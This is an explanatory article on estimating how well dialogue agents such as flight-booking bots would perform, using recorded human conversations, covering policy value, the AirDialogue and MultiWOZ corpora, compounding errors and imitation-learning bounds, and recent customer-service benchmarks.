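# Evaluating dialogue agents from recorded human conversations

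## What an evaluation of a dialogue agent tries to estimate

A dialogue agent is an automated system that talks with a user over several turns, often to complete a task such as booking a flight or returning a purchase. Before releasing a new agent, developers want to know how well it will serve its users. They can test it directly by letting people talk to it, but this takes time and money. Many companies and research groups have large collections of recorded conversations, including some in which a person, such as a call-centre worker, did the job the new agent is meant to do. Off-policy evaluation methods use conversations held by one agent to estimate how well another would do. These methods and their vocabulary come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which systems act, receive a score and adjust.

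### A flight booking as a sequence of decisions

Suppose a customer writes that she wants to fly from San Francisco to Washington. The agent asks for her dates, and she says she will leave on 12 August and return on 14 August. The agent asks whether she has any other requirements, and she says she wants to leave in the afternoon. The agent searches a database and proposes the cheapest flight that fits, and she accepts. It then records her name, the flight number and the status "booked". This example follows the pattern of *AirDialogue* (Wei, Le and colleagues, 2018), which collected 402,038 roughly similar conversations between pairs of people.

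Each time the agent has to speak, its state is the whole conversation so far. The first state is the customer's opening message, and the second is that message plus the agent's question about dates and her answer. The agent's reply is called an action in reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible reply in each state. For an agent built on a language model, the policy comes from the model's probabilities over strings of words. A human agent also has a policy, in the sense that an experienced clerk in a given state is more likely to ask some questions than others, but nobody can write the probabilities down.

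This way of describing dialogue is older than language models. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to NJFun, a telephone system that suggested things to do in New Jersey. They thought the full record of the conversation was an obvious choice of state, but they had too few conversations to learn from, so they reduced each state to a few features. The system chose only whether to ask an open or a narrow question and whether to confirm what it had heard, yet it had 2<sup>42</sup> possible policies. Today's language models read the whole transcript before each reply, so the full conversation can serve as the state.

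The score usually comes only at the end of the conversation. In AirDialogue, a program compares the name, flight and status the agent files with the correct ones, which follow from the customer's requirements and the flight database. The name counts for 0.2 of the score, the flight for 0.5 and the status for 0.3, so an agent that books the right passenger on the wrong flight gets 0.5. A second version of the score gives partial credit for a flight that resembles the right one. An average AirDialogue conversation has about 14 turns but yields a single number, so a developer cannot tell from the score which turn caused a failure.

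*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents on airline and retail tasks, uses a stricter rule of the same type. The agent scores 1 if it leaves the database identical to the correct one and its messages contain all the information the user needed, and 0 otherwise.

A rule like this is one of several ways to score a conversation, and different scores can give different results. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people played the customer in τ-bench tasks and then said whether the agent had done the job. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored 0 to be successes, and 33% of those it scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Some of this disagreement may come from flaws in the benchmark, since later audits found problems in its tasks and scoring, and some may come from customers who were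 happy with an outcome that the airline's rules forbade. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of nearly 250 sources, points out that an agent can also complete every request and still fail its user if its replies are confusing or inconsistent. A developer has to choose a score before any method can estimate its average.

### Policy value, and the user as environment

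The policy value is the average score that an agent would earn in live conversations with users. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, write it as an expected final score:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,[R(h)]=\sum_h P_\pi(h)\,R(h)$$

Here π is the agent's policy, h is a complete conversation, R(h) is its final score and P<sub>π</sub>(h) is the probability that the conversation takes place when this agent talks with users. That probability is a product, with one factor for each thing anyone says:

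$$P_\pi(h)=\mu(e_0)\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}U(e_t\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The factor μ(e<sub>0</sub>) is the chance that a user opens with the message e<sub>0</sub>. Each π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) is the chance that the agent gives reply a<sub>t</sub> in state s<sub>t</sub>. Each U(e<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) is the chance that the user then answers with e<sub>t</sub>. T is the number of replies the agent gives before the conversation ends.

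Developers have the scoring rule, and they have access to π because they can run the agent as often as they like. They have no formula for μ and U, which describe how people behave, and most of the difficulty of evaluation comes from that.

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever responds to an agent's actions. For a robot that is the physical world, and for a dialogue agent it is mainly the user. The factor U depends on a<sub>t</sub> because users respond to what the agent has just said. "How may I help you?" invites almost any sentence, as Singh and colleagues observed, whereas "Please tell me the location you are interested in" mostly gets the name of a place. Users also respond to the agent's mistakes. In one of the airline conversations that Zhou and colleagues recorded, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The customer first apologised and corrected it, and later wrote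 only "Wrong reservation", twice. The customer would not have sent those messages if the agent had found the right reservation at once.

The environment also includes databases, but they are easier to deal with. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes τ-bench in these terms and distinguishes database calls, which have fixed results, from messages to the user, which have uncertain ones. The uncertainty arises partly because the user has information that the agent has not yet heard, such as a price limit or a preferred hour. Two customers may open with identical words but want different flights, and U has to cover both.

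A made-up example shows how the parts combine. Suppose the cheapest flight to Washington leaves at six in the morning. In 80% of conversations, the agent asks about other requirements, learns that the customer wants to fly in the afternoon, and scores 1. In the other 20%, it skips the question and proposes the early flight. If half of those customers object to the hour and the agent then finds the right flight, another 10% of conversations score 1 and the last 10% score 0.5. The policy value is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.95. The same agent would have a value of 0.90 if customers never objected and 1.00 if they always did, so an evaluation needs information about how people react to the agent's mistakes.

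### Live evaluation and evaluation from recordings

In live evaluation, testers have the agent talk with real users and average the scores. Because these users supply every U in the formula, the average approaches the policy value as the number of conversations grows.

Testing agents with people takes a lot of their time. Jiang and colleagues asked 20 people to talk with each of 24 flight-booking agents five times, for 100 conversations per agent and 2,400 in total. At 4.7 minutes each, the average length of an AirDialogue conversation, that is about 188 hours. A hundred conversations also give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. If an agent books the right ticket 60% of the time, the margin of error is about ten percentage points in either direction, and reducing it to two points takes about 2,300 independent conversations per agent. Zhou and colleagues needed 451 participants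 to test a single service agent, built on the language model GPT-5.2, on 165 airline and retail tasks. It succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations.

Paid participants also differ from customers because they act out a goal that someone has given them and lose nothing if the ticket is wrong. *SimLab* (2025), which compares evaluation methods for conversational search systems, notes that nobody can repeat such a study exactly because experimenters cannot control how participants behave.

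A company with a live product can also run an A/B test, assigning users at random to the old or new version and comparing the results. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath et al., 2026) describes the limits of such tests for an assistant at Meta. Each test uses up user traffic and takes seven days to produce results, and a typical test settles only a few of the comparisons teams want to make. Tests can also harm real users, for example when an agent cancels the wrong ticket.

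Offline evaluation avoids all this by using existing data, but its results are still estimates of a live quantity and need to be checked against live results. Li and colleagues made this check. They cut 4,832 logged conversations off at a chosen user message, had each candidate version write the next reply, and used a classifier to predict from that reply whether the user would soon come back. The classifier's raw score pointed in the wrong direction in 31 of 113 comparisons with later A/B tests. After the team fitted a correction to earlier experiments, the score pointed in the wrong direction in none of the comparisons. An offline score can therefore help in choosing which candidates to test, but only the live experiments could show that the raw score was often wrong.

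When the recorded conversations come from the agent being evaluated, averaging their scores is enough, and this is called on-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning. Usually the conversations come from a different agent. The policy that produced them is called the behaviour policy, and the agent that the developers want to evaluate is the target policy. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le et al., 2019) defines off-policy evaluation as estimating the value of a target policy using only historical data that another policy generated. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2026) applies the same definition to agents built on language models and treats the behaviour policy as unknown, since logs may mix several models and prompts.

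In a human-human corpus, where people took both roles, the behaviour policy is that of the human agents. Averaging the recorded scores then gives the value of the wrong policy. The human agents in AirDialogue averaged 0.93 on the strict version of the score, which measures how well those people book flights and leaves the dialogue agent's value unknown. Developers have four main ways of getting from the recordings to a number for the target policy:

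- They can compare the agent's replies with what the human agent said at the same point in the transcript, for instance by counting shared words.
- They can reweight the recorded conversations so that those the target policy would be likely to produce count for more, as *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does, one turn at a time, with the logs of a health-coaching agent.
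- They can train a critic, a model that predicts the final score from the present state and the next reply, as *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) does with logged conversations and as Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did with a human-human corpus.
- They can build a simulated user, a program that plays the customer, and let the agent talk to that.

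All four depend on what the recordings contain. The human agents in AirDialogue brought 88.5% of their conversations to a perfect final state, while dialogue agents "have many failure modes", according to Jiang and colleagues. A human-human corpus therefore holds few conversations that went wrong, and even fewer that went wrong the way a program's would. If every human agent asks about other requirements, no recorded customer responds to the offer of an unwanted six o'clock flight, and we can't tell from the corpus whether the value of the agent in the example is 0.90 or 1.00.

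## What human-human booking corpora contain

Much of the research on evaluating booking agents from recordings relies on two corpora, AirDialogue and a collection of tourist enquiries called MultiWOZ. In both, people acted out computer-generated tasks. Recordings of real customers also exist, but companies rarely publish them.

### Making AirDialogue

A program that Wei and colleagues call a context generator set up each AirDialogue conversation. It drew a goal for the customer (book a flight in 80% of cases, change one in 10%, cancel one in 10%) and a list of travel requirements. Every customer had two airports and two dates. Three quarters had a price limit, and nearly all had a limit on connections. Only 10% wanted a particular cabin class, 5% a standard-fare airline and 10% a particular time of day. For the agent, the program produced a different table of 30 flights for each conversation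 and a note of whether the customer already had a reservation.

Two people then typed messages to each other. The customer saw only the goal and the requirements, while the agent saw only the flights and the reservation note. The agent also had a search tool that returned the cheapest flights for the requirements they entered. At the end, the agent filed a name, a flight and one of five statuses: booked, changed, cancelled, no flight found or no reservation. Most of the annotators worked on the project full time for more than six months, and a manager checked 5–6% of the conversations each day.

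Some tasks are much rarer than others. Only 10% of customers have a reservation. If the generator draws goals and reservations independently, about 18% of conversations should end in "no reservation" and at most 1% in a changed flight. In a corpus of 402,038 conversations, that is at most about 4,000 completed changes.

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for air_dialogue* reproduces one complete conversation from the corpus. The customer, Emily Edwards, has to fly from Dallas to Washington on 12 June and return on the afternoon of 14 June, for at most $200 and with at most one connection. She gives her name and asks for help with a ticket. The agent asks for her dates and then the airport codes, asks her to wait, and offers a flight with one connection for $200. She accepts, the agent confirms, and they thank each other. The exchange takes 17 messages and a little under seven minutes.

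The booking is correct, but the customer never mentioned her price limit, her connection limit or her preference for an afternoon return, and the agent never asked. Only two of the 30 flights matched her airports and dates. One cost $1,000, and the other cost $200 and happened to return at three in the afternoon. An agent can therefore get a perfect score in this corpus without asking the right questions.

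### How well the human agents did

Human agents did far better on the test conversations than the best program Wei and colleagues trained, which talked with another program in the customer's role:

| What the agent files | Weight in the score | Human agents correct | Best program correct (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.2 | 98% | 1% |
| Flight | 0.5 | 91.4% | 3% |
| Status | 0.3 | 91.8% | 28% |
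| Weighted total | | 0.93 | 0.10 |

The second version of the score, which gives partial credit, compares names letter by letter and measures how far the chosen flight f is from the nearest correct one:

$$\text{score}(f)=1-\frac{\min_{f'\in F_g} d(f,f')}{\max_{f_1\in F,\;f_2\in F_g} d(f_1,f_2)}$$

Here F is the set of all flights in the table, F<sub>g</sub> is the set of correct ones (several may be equally good), and d adds up the differences in features such as price and time. The flights in the table that are furthest from correct score 0. The human agents' total on this version is 0.94.

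The gap in the table has since closed. In *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Snell, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a program built on GPT-2, a small language model. It completed 88% of the tasks with a simulated customer, the same success rate they report for the human agents.

Some part of the final answer is wrong in 11.5% of the AirDialogue conversations, or about 46,000 of them. Jiang and colleagues call the conversations "near-perfect golden samples" because human agents "almost always" book the right ticket, but this overstates the scores.

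However, they wrote this to explain why they would not use human conversations as behaviour data for off-policy evaluation. No such method works well when the target policy often reaches states that are rare in the recordings, and they expected automated agents to do so. For ENIGMA, their own evaluation method, they instead used the live conversations with their 24 booking agents. They did train those agents on AirDialogue, so they accepted the corpus as a source of good examples and objected only to using it as evidence for evaluation.

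For that argument, the kind of failure matters more than the number of failures. Wei and colleagues traced 85% of the human errors to the communication of flight requirements, and another 6.8% to wrong search conditions that made the tool return nothing. The scores suggest the effect of these errors. In the test conversations, 8.6% of flights and 8.2% of statuses were wrong. If only 11.5% of conversations contain any error, at least 5.3% must contain both a wrong flight and a wrong status. In those conversations, the agent made a more serious error than picking a slightly worse flight. It may have reported that no flight existed when one did, or booked one when none was suitable.

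The customer cannot see the flight table, so she usually cannot tell that a booking is wrong and thanks the agent as she would for a correct one. Snell and colleagues found that customers rarely reject the first flight the agent offers. The 46,000 failures are useful for learning which final answers are wrong, but they contain few examples of a customer reacting to a mistake. Jiang and colleagues' conclusion is better supported than their description of the corpus.

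### MultiWOZ

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,438 typed conversations between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre in Cambridge, England. The clerk is a person playing the automated system, whom researchers call the wizard, after the Wizard of Oz method. The conversations cover hotels, restaurants, trains, taxis, attractions, hospitals and the police. About two thirds of them (7,032) cover at least two of these topics and average 15.4 turns, while the rest average 8.9.

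A program again wrote the tasks. A tourist might need a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, for three people and five nights from Monday, and then a moderately priced Australasian restaurant nearby. Some tasks deliberately included a request that matched nothing in the database and gave the tourist a second choice, such as British food. The interface showed the task a little at a time. The clerk entered each request in a web form that searched the database, then used the results to reply.

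Several of the 1,249 workers could contribute to the same conversation, each reading the history before writing the next message. This made collection cheap, and the team found few incoherent conversations. But a tourist whose messages are written by different people is unlikely to grow impatient with the clerk.

Annotators reported conversations with confusing messages or in which someone had not followed the task, which allowed the team to correct many of the errors. The team also corrected or deleted conversations that were very short or had missing turns. The validation and test sets each contain 1,000 conversations, all of which completed the whole task.

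Surprisingly, the human clerks do not score 100% on the test set, even though Budzianowski and colleagues chose its conversations for their success. When Lubis and colleagues ran the standard automatic checks, the clerks offered what the tourist had asked for in 90.4% of conversations and also supplied all the requested information in 82.3%. The remaining 17.7% probably has more to do with the automatic check than with the clerks. A developer who compares an agent with the human rate of 82.3% is using one program's score for conversations that another check had already passed as complete.

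### What role-played conversations record, and what they lack

Role-played corpora are good records of what customers want and how they ask for it. AirDialogue pairs every conversation with the customer's full list of requirements, so a developer can see the different ways people express the same need. One customer writes "Aug 12-14" and another "12/13 and 12/15". The vocabulary is large, with 25,621 distinct words in AirDialogue and 23,689 in the training part of MultiWOZ. AirDialogue also logs what the agent typed into the search tool, and when, for 36.1% of its conversations. The corpora capture the usual order of a booking, from the request through dates and places to an offer and a confirmation, and they are good evidence of the user's side of the conversation in these ordinary states.

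These corpora also show several acceptable ways of answering the same message. Mosig, Vlasov and Nichol (2020), in *Where is the context?*, trained a model to memorise which type of reply follows which history in MultiWOZ. If each history always led to the same type of reply, the model would have scored 1.0 on the conversations it had memorised, but it scored 0.84. A clerk with a few restaurants available may recommend one, list them all or ask for more details, depending on the clerk's mood and character. Only 1,691 of the 8,534 conversations the researchers could process were free of such ambiguity. This variety makes it harder to train a system to give the single correct reply, but it helps off-policy evaluation, because an agent that lists restaurants where most clerks recommend one still has precedents in the data. However, the clerks' varied replies are sensible ones, and include little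 of what a malfunctioning program would do.

Mosig and colleagues also found that earlier turns matter very little in MultiWOZ conversations. When they cut the history available to their models from ten events to two, the scores barely changed. This suggests that MultiWOZ contains few conversations in which an early mistake comes to light much later, since the earlier turns would matter a great deal in those. Mosig and colleagues suspect that the role-play is the cause, because workers who only pretend to want a hotel do not care about the answer and want to finish as soon as possible.

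What this means for evaluation is clearest from the things that go wrong in automated bookings:

- **Wrong bookings.** AirDialogue contains them, but the customer seldom finds out, so there are few complaints to learn from.
- **Misunderstood dates.** The customer types the date, the agent copies it into a form, and the offer may not repeat it. In the Dallas conversation the agent mentioned only the price and the number of connections.
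- **Repeated questions.** A clerk with the customer's dates on the screen has little reason to ask for them again, so the corpora offer little evidence of how a customer responds to the third identical question.
- **Repairs and abandoned calls.** None of AirDialogue's five final statuses stands for a customer who gives up, and the MultiWOZ team corrected or deleted suspiciously short conversations.

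Jason Williams and Steve Young warned in 2007, long before these corpora existed, that human-human conversations do not contain the same distribution of understanding errors as conversations with machines (quoted in Serban, Lowe and colleagues, 2015, *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*). *CoPrUS* (2024) cites an earlier analysis that found a communication error in 28–32% of spoken conversations, or 19% excluding speech recognition errors. To make a booking benchmark more realistic, *CoPrUS* adds artificial misunderstandings to 18% of its conversations. The user's reactions to them are also invented, so the additions can test whether an agent copes with confusion but provide no evidence about how real customers behave.

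Human-human booking corpora mostly lack conversations that recover from an agent's mistake, but these do occur with automated agents. Experts read 130 conversations with *AuGPT* (2021), a booking program trained partly on MultiWOZ, and found at least one error in 50 of them. Of those 50 conversations, 17 failed and the other 33 recovered.

### Transcripts of real service calls

Some human-human corpora are not role-play, so findings about AirDialogue may not apply to a company's own call recordings. Gung, Moeng and colleagues (2023) argue in *NatCS* that existing booking corpora are not representative of real customer support. Better imitations are hard to make because playing an expert support agent convincingly takes training, as *Intent Induction from Conversations for Task-Oriented Dialogue Track at DSTC 11* (2023) points out.

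Real calls are longer than AirDialogue conversations, which average 115 words. Transcripts from 20 companies in *AI Knowledge Assist* (2025) average 855. Transcripts of real calls are also less reliable, because they come from speech recognition. The speech recognition system used in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), whose transcripts come from 12 industries, had a word error rate of 11.2%. At that rate, an 855-word call would contain nearly 100 errors, some of which could be in dates or prices.

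Human agents also fail often. The customer-service chats in *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) are labelled by whether the agent resolved the problem, so a developer can study the unresolved ones. Sales calls are an extreme case. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) analyses 11,627 calls in which 79 salespeople offered mobile subscribers a new electricity provider, and only 5.5% ended in a sale. The failed calls lasted 169 seconds on average and the successful ones 630, and salespeople responded to early signs that a call would fail. Unlike AirDialogue, these recordings contain many customers who lose interest. But most people who decline a new electricity contract are not reacting to a salesperson's mistake, so a low success rate does not by itself mean that the calls contain the missing errors.

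Real transcripts also omit things the agent knew. They don't record the caller's tone of voice. A support agent may have the customer's account history on the screen, and researchers replace names and account numbers with placeholders before using the data. Suppose agents offer refunds mainly to customers whose records show years of loyalty, and these customers are easy to please anyway. Refunds will then coincide with happy customers in the transcripts, and an evaluation method will attribute to refunds an effect that is partly due to loyalty. Statisticians call such a hidden cause a confounder.

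Role-play can avoid the problem if the researchers keep everything the agent saw. AirDialogue includes the flight table and the reservation note for each conversation. MultiWOZ is less complete because its labels leave out whether a suitable venue was available when the clerk replied. When Mosig and colleagues added that information, their memorising model's score rose from 0.84 to 0.87.

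## How conversations change when the agent is a machine

A customer's conversation with a dialogue agent can differ from the human-human recordings for two reasons. The agent may give replies that a human agent would not have given, and the customer may behave differently because she is talking to a machine. Changing the agent replaces the human agents' reply probabilities with π in the formula for policy value. This changes how often each state occurs, which is called the policy's state distribution, even if customers still follow the same rule U, because they are reacting to different replies. If people also treat machines differently, μ and U change as well.

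### One wrong date in a phone booking

Suppose the customer who wants to fly to Washington on 12 August and return on 14 August phones a voice agent. "Fourteenth" sounds like "fifteenth" on a bad line, and the agent records the fifteenth. The call might continue as follows:

1. The agent reads the dates back as the twelfth and the fifteenth, and the customer corrects it.
2. The agent apologises but leaves the old date in its search, and offers a flight that returns on the fifteenth.
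3. The customer says, more curtly than before, that this is the wrong day. The agent starts the booking again and asks where she is flying from.
4. The customer has already answered that question. She may answer it again, ask for a person or hang up.

AirDialogue has few states like these, because its customers seldom discover a mistake and its human agents rarely need to repeat a question. Cases where an agent offers a flight on the wrong day right after being corrected would be even rarer.

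The wrong date stays in every later state of the call, even if the agent eventually books the right flight. But requiring a recorded conversation to match exactly is too strict, since almost any two long conversations differ somewhere, even two between people. A developer needs recorded conversations that are similar enough to predict the customer's next message. A conversation can recover in this sense, because once the agent has the right date and asks for the passenger's name, the customer will probably give it much as she would have without the mistake.

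The agent may also make an error without revealing it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a customer who says "Not before 6 p.m." and an agent that stores the condition as "before 6 p.m." The agent then excludes the right flight, so every offer it makes is wrong, however well it handles the later turns. When the customer rejects an offer, her answer shows that the flight was wrong but not which of her conditions the agent misread.

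Morosini and colleagues show that, in the simplest case, an agent can find its likely error by counting. This case assumes that the agent has misread exactly one condition and that all flights and misreadings are equally plausible beforehand. If six flights violate only the departure time and two violate only the price limit, the chance that the agent misread the departure time is six in eight. The full method handles several errors at once and decides whether to keep each suspect condition, drop it or ask the customer to confirm it. After a first failure, agents using the method needed 46–79% fewer extra turns to reach the right answer than agents using the best competing method. How a conversation continues after a failure therefore depends on how the agent repairs its mistakes, so recordings of one agent's repairs may be a poor guide to another's.

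### How quickly conversations leave the human pattern

Small error rates add up over a conversation. Assume that the agent has a 5% chance of making its first slip on each turn and never recovers from one. The chance that a conversation of T agent turns contains a slip is

$$1-(1-0.05)^T$$

which is 40% for ten turns. An agent that behaves like a human clerk on 95% of its turns would thus leave the human pattern in two conversations out of five.

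The proportion of turns that come after a slip is smaller, because many slips happen late. Turn t comes after a slip with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>t−1</sup>, which is 0 on the first turn, 19% on the fifth and 37% on the tenth. The average over ten turns is about 20%. On those turns the agent is in a state that the human recordings probably don't contain.

Real service calls can be much longer. The product-support calls analysed in *The Behavior Gap* (Baidya, Das and Gao, 2025) averaged 120 turns, about 60 each for customer and agent. The table compares several conversation lengths. Its last column drops the assumption that a conversation never recovers after a slip, and instead gives it a one-half chance of returning to normal on each later turn.

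| Agent turns | Conversations with at least one slip | Turns after a slip, without recovery | Turns in an unfamiliar state, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 10% | 6% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% | 7% |
| 20 | 64% | 36% | 8% |
| 60 | 95% | 68% | 9% |

Conversation length greatly affects an agent's policy value when the agent cannot recover from mistakes, but has very little effect when it usually can. An agent's ability to recover therefore affects its policy value about as much as how often it makes mistakes.

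Evidence on recovery is mixed. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 language models on six kinds of task, with a simulated user giving the instructions either all at once or gradually. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came gradually, and models that took a wrong turn did not recover. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and reports a method that reduced the drop substantially by addressing this gap. The assumption of no recovery therefore fits some agents better than others. It was already too pessimistic for the booking program AuGPT, which recovered from most of its errors.

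Conversations that leave the human pattern also limit how precisely human recordings can determine a policy's value. If 40% of conversations leave it, and each of those may score anything between 0 and 1, the recordings are compatible with policy values as much as 0.40 apart.

### A bound from imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a program to act as an expert does, usually by having it predict the expert's next action in recorded examples. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this differs from ordinary prediction because the program's own actions influence the situations it faces next. They also worked out how much this can harm the program's performance.

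Let T be the number of turns, and let each turn have a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the program acts differently from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert reaches. If J(π) is the program's expected total cost and J(π*) the expert's, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

With ten turns and an ε of 0.05, the extra cost can be as high as 5, or half the turns. If each error affected only its own turn, the extra cost would be Tε, or 0.5.

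The chance that the program has departed from the expert's behaviour by any given turn is at most Tε, or 50% in this case. Once it has departed, each turn adds at most 1 to the loss, so departures add at most 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the expected loss over ten turns.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems reach this limit. An agent reaches it, for example, if it gets its opening turn wrong in half of all conversations, never makes a first error later, and never recovers. Its error rate averages 5% over ten turns, and it spoils an average of five turns per conversation. If the same errors are spread evenly over the turns, as in the table, about 2.4 turns per conversation are slips or follow one, which is about half the bound.

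The bound is also useless for long conversations. The total error over T turns cannot exceed T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the limit as the smaller of T and T²ε. When the error rate ε is 5%, the two are equal at 20 turns, and in any longer conversation the bound allows every turn to go wrong.

The quadratic term matters most when every turn adds to the loss, for example by taking up the customer's time. Booking tasks usually have one score at the end, which an agent can lose only once. For a total score that ranges from 0 to R, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate the older bound as proportional to RTε. With a final score between 0 and 1, ten turns and a 5% error rate, an agent that never recovers from an error loses at most 0.5 compared with the expert, and at most 0.40 if its errors are spread evenly across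 turns.

Both figures can be too pessimistic if the conversation can recover from a mistake. Suppose the agent makes one mistake and the expert then takes over, and let u be the most that such a mistake can add to the total cost. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most uTε. In the call about the wrong date, u would be 2 if a human agent who took over needed at most two extra turns to correct the mistake. The bound for ten turns would fall from 5 to 1. If a single mistake can ruin all the remaining turns, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

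In uTε, however, ε is the program's error rate in the states that the program itself reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. A developer can estimate the error rate for T²ε from human recordings, but needs conversations with the program to estimate the one for uTε. The factor u depends on how well the expert, rather than the program, recovers from a mistake. A program that gets stuck after its own mistakes has a high error rate in the states that follow them, even if any human agent could have rescued the conversation.

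Later work showed that errors need not compound under some conditions. Foster and colleagues studied programs that learn by maximising the probability they give to the expert's recorded actions, which is also how language models learn to predict text. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state and the program uses one policy throughout, the program's shortfall against the expert does not grow with the length of the task, provided that the total score stays within a fixed range. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall stayed level or shrank as the task became longer. When the expert's behaviour varies, as the MultiWOZ clerks' does, the shortfall can again grow with the square of the task's length if every turn has its own score, unless something like the ability to recover from mistakes prevents it.

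These results assume that the program can represent the expert's policy and learns from the expert's data. Many current service agents are general language models that work from written instructions and have not been trained to copy a particular company's staff, so their ε may be far above 5%.

### How language-model agents differ from human experts

Baidya and colleagues, at the software company Intuit, gave an agent a recorded conversation up to a customer's message, asked it for the next reply, and compared this with the human agent's reply. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.3-70B, all now old. Each could use tools such as a hotel search, and none was trained on the tasks.

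The conversations were 1,000 typed bookings from MultiWOZ, 987 phone bookings from its spoken version, SpokenWOZ, and a private set of real product-support calls. The paper gives the number of support calls as 53 in one place and 832 in another. The researchers kept only those in which GPT-4o judged that the human agent's replies had served the customer well.

They compared the replies in three ways:

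- **Dialogue acts**, meaning what a reply does, such as asking for information, making an offer or apologising.
- **Tool use**, such as looking up an article or transferring the call.
- **Use of knowledge**, meaning how much of the text an agent had looked up it copied, and how far it condensed the rest.

For the first two, they calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's choices that the human also made with the share of the human's choices that the agent also made. A score of 1 means the choices match completely. If the human asks for a date, and the agent asks for a date and also recommends a hotel, the F1 score for that reply is 0.67.

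On the support calls, GPT-4o scored 0.464 for dialogue acts and 0.139 for tool use. The agents used more dialogue acts per reply than the human experts and used tools more often. They also copied more of what they had looked up, even when they were instructed to be concise and the earlier human replies in the conversation were short. The differences in dialogue acts grew with task complexity (correlation 0.963), but three tasks are weak evidence for a general trend.

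Some of the gap comes from the measurement. GPT-4o also labelled the dialogue acts, and its labels for the types used on the support calls scored only 0.745 against human ones. Nobody had recorded which tools the human experts used, so another GPT-4o classifier inferred the tools from their replies. The study also compared each agent with only one human. Two good support workers would differ, as the clerks in MultiWOZ do, but the study doesn't measure by how much. The true gap between an agent and a typical expert is therefore probably smaller than an F1 score of 0.139 suggests.

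A GPT-4o evaluator mostly gave higher quality scores to replies that matched the human's choices. Telling the agent which dialogue acts the human had used raised its scores on the support calls by 22.4% on average, and telling it which tools the human had used raised them by 26.3%. The evaluator had the human conversation as context, though, so it may have favoured replies that suited the human's way of handling the call.

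This design measures how often an agent departs from human behaviour when the preceding conversation is between humans. The next message in the transcript answers the human's reply, whatever the agent wrote, so the study cannot measure the consequences of a departure. These could be large, because if a quarter of an agent's replies led to a different reaction from the customer, 94% of ten-turn conversations would diverge from the transcript by the end. Most of those divergences need not come from mistakes, since a longer reply with two questions will often get a different answer from a short reply with one.

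### How agents fail at service tasks

In more recent tests, agents hold whole conversations and researchers record what goes wrong. *τ²-bench*, the successor to τ-bench, includes 50 airline tasks in which a simulated customer makes a request and the agent can change a reservations database. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports running each task twice with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, as the agent. The agent acted wrongly in 54 of the 100 conversations. In 35 of these, the only errors were extra database changes. In 9, it used the right tools with wrong details, and in 10 it made both kinds of error. It passed 39% of the conversations.

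Extra database changes are especially unlike anything in a corpus such as AirDialogue, where the agent files one result at the end of the conversation. In τ²-bench, an agent can cancel a reservation halfway through and keep talking to the customer. AirDialogue has no conversation in which a customer learns that her ticket has been cancelled while she is still asking about it.

Agents also fail by misunderstanding the customer. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with emotional customers, used a language model to classify the errors in failed conversations. The agents failed mainly because they misread the request or carried out the required steps wrongly, and much less often because they ignored the customer's feelings. The most common kind of error varied a lot between types of service, so a developer may learn little about an agent's errors with flights from studying its errors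 in selling shoes.

Voice agents completed far fewer tasks than a text agent in *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which tested commercial voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks. A text agent built on GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. The voice agents completed 31–51% with clear American speech and no interruptions, and 26–38% with background noise, varied accents and natural interruptions. The researchers read 91 of the failed conversations and blamed the agent in 79–90% of them.

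Ray and colleagues give an example similar to the wrong date, in which an agent mishears a customer's name and so cannot confirm her identity. It may ask her to spell the name, mishear a letter, and then make another mistake when combining what she said over several turns. The systems had instructions to ask for names letter by letter, which may help them but also makes the conversations unlike any typed booking.

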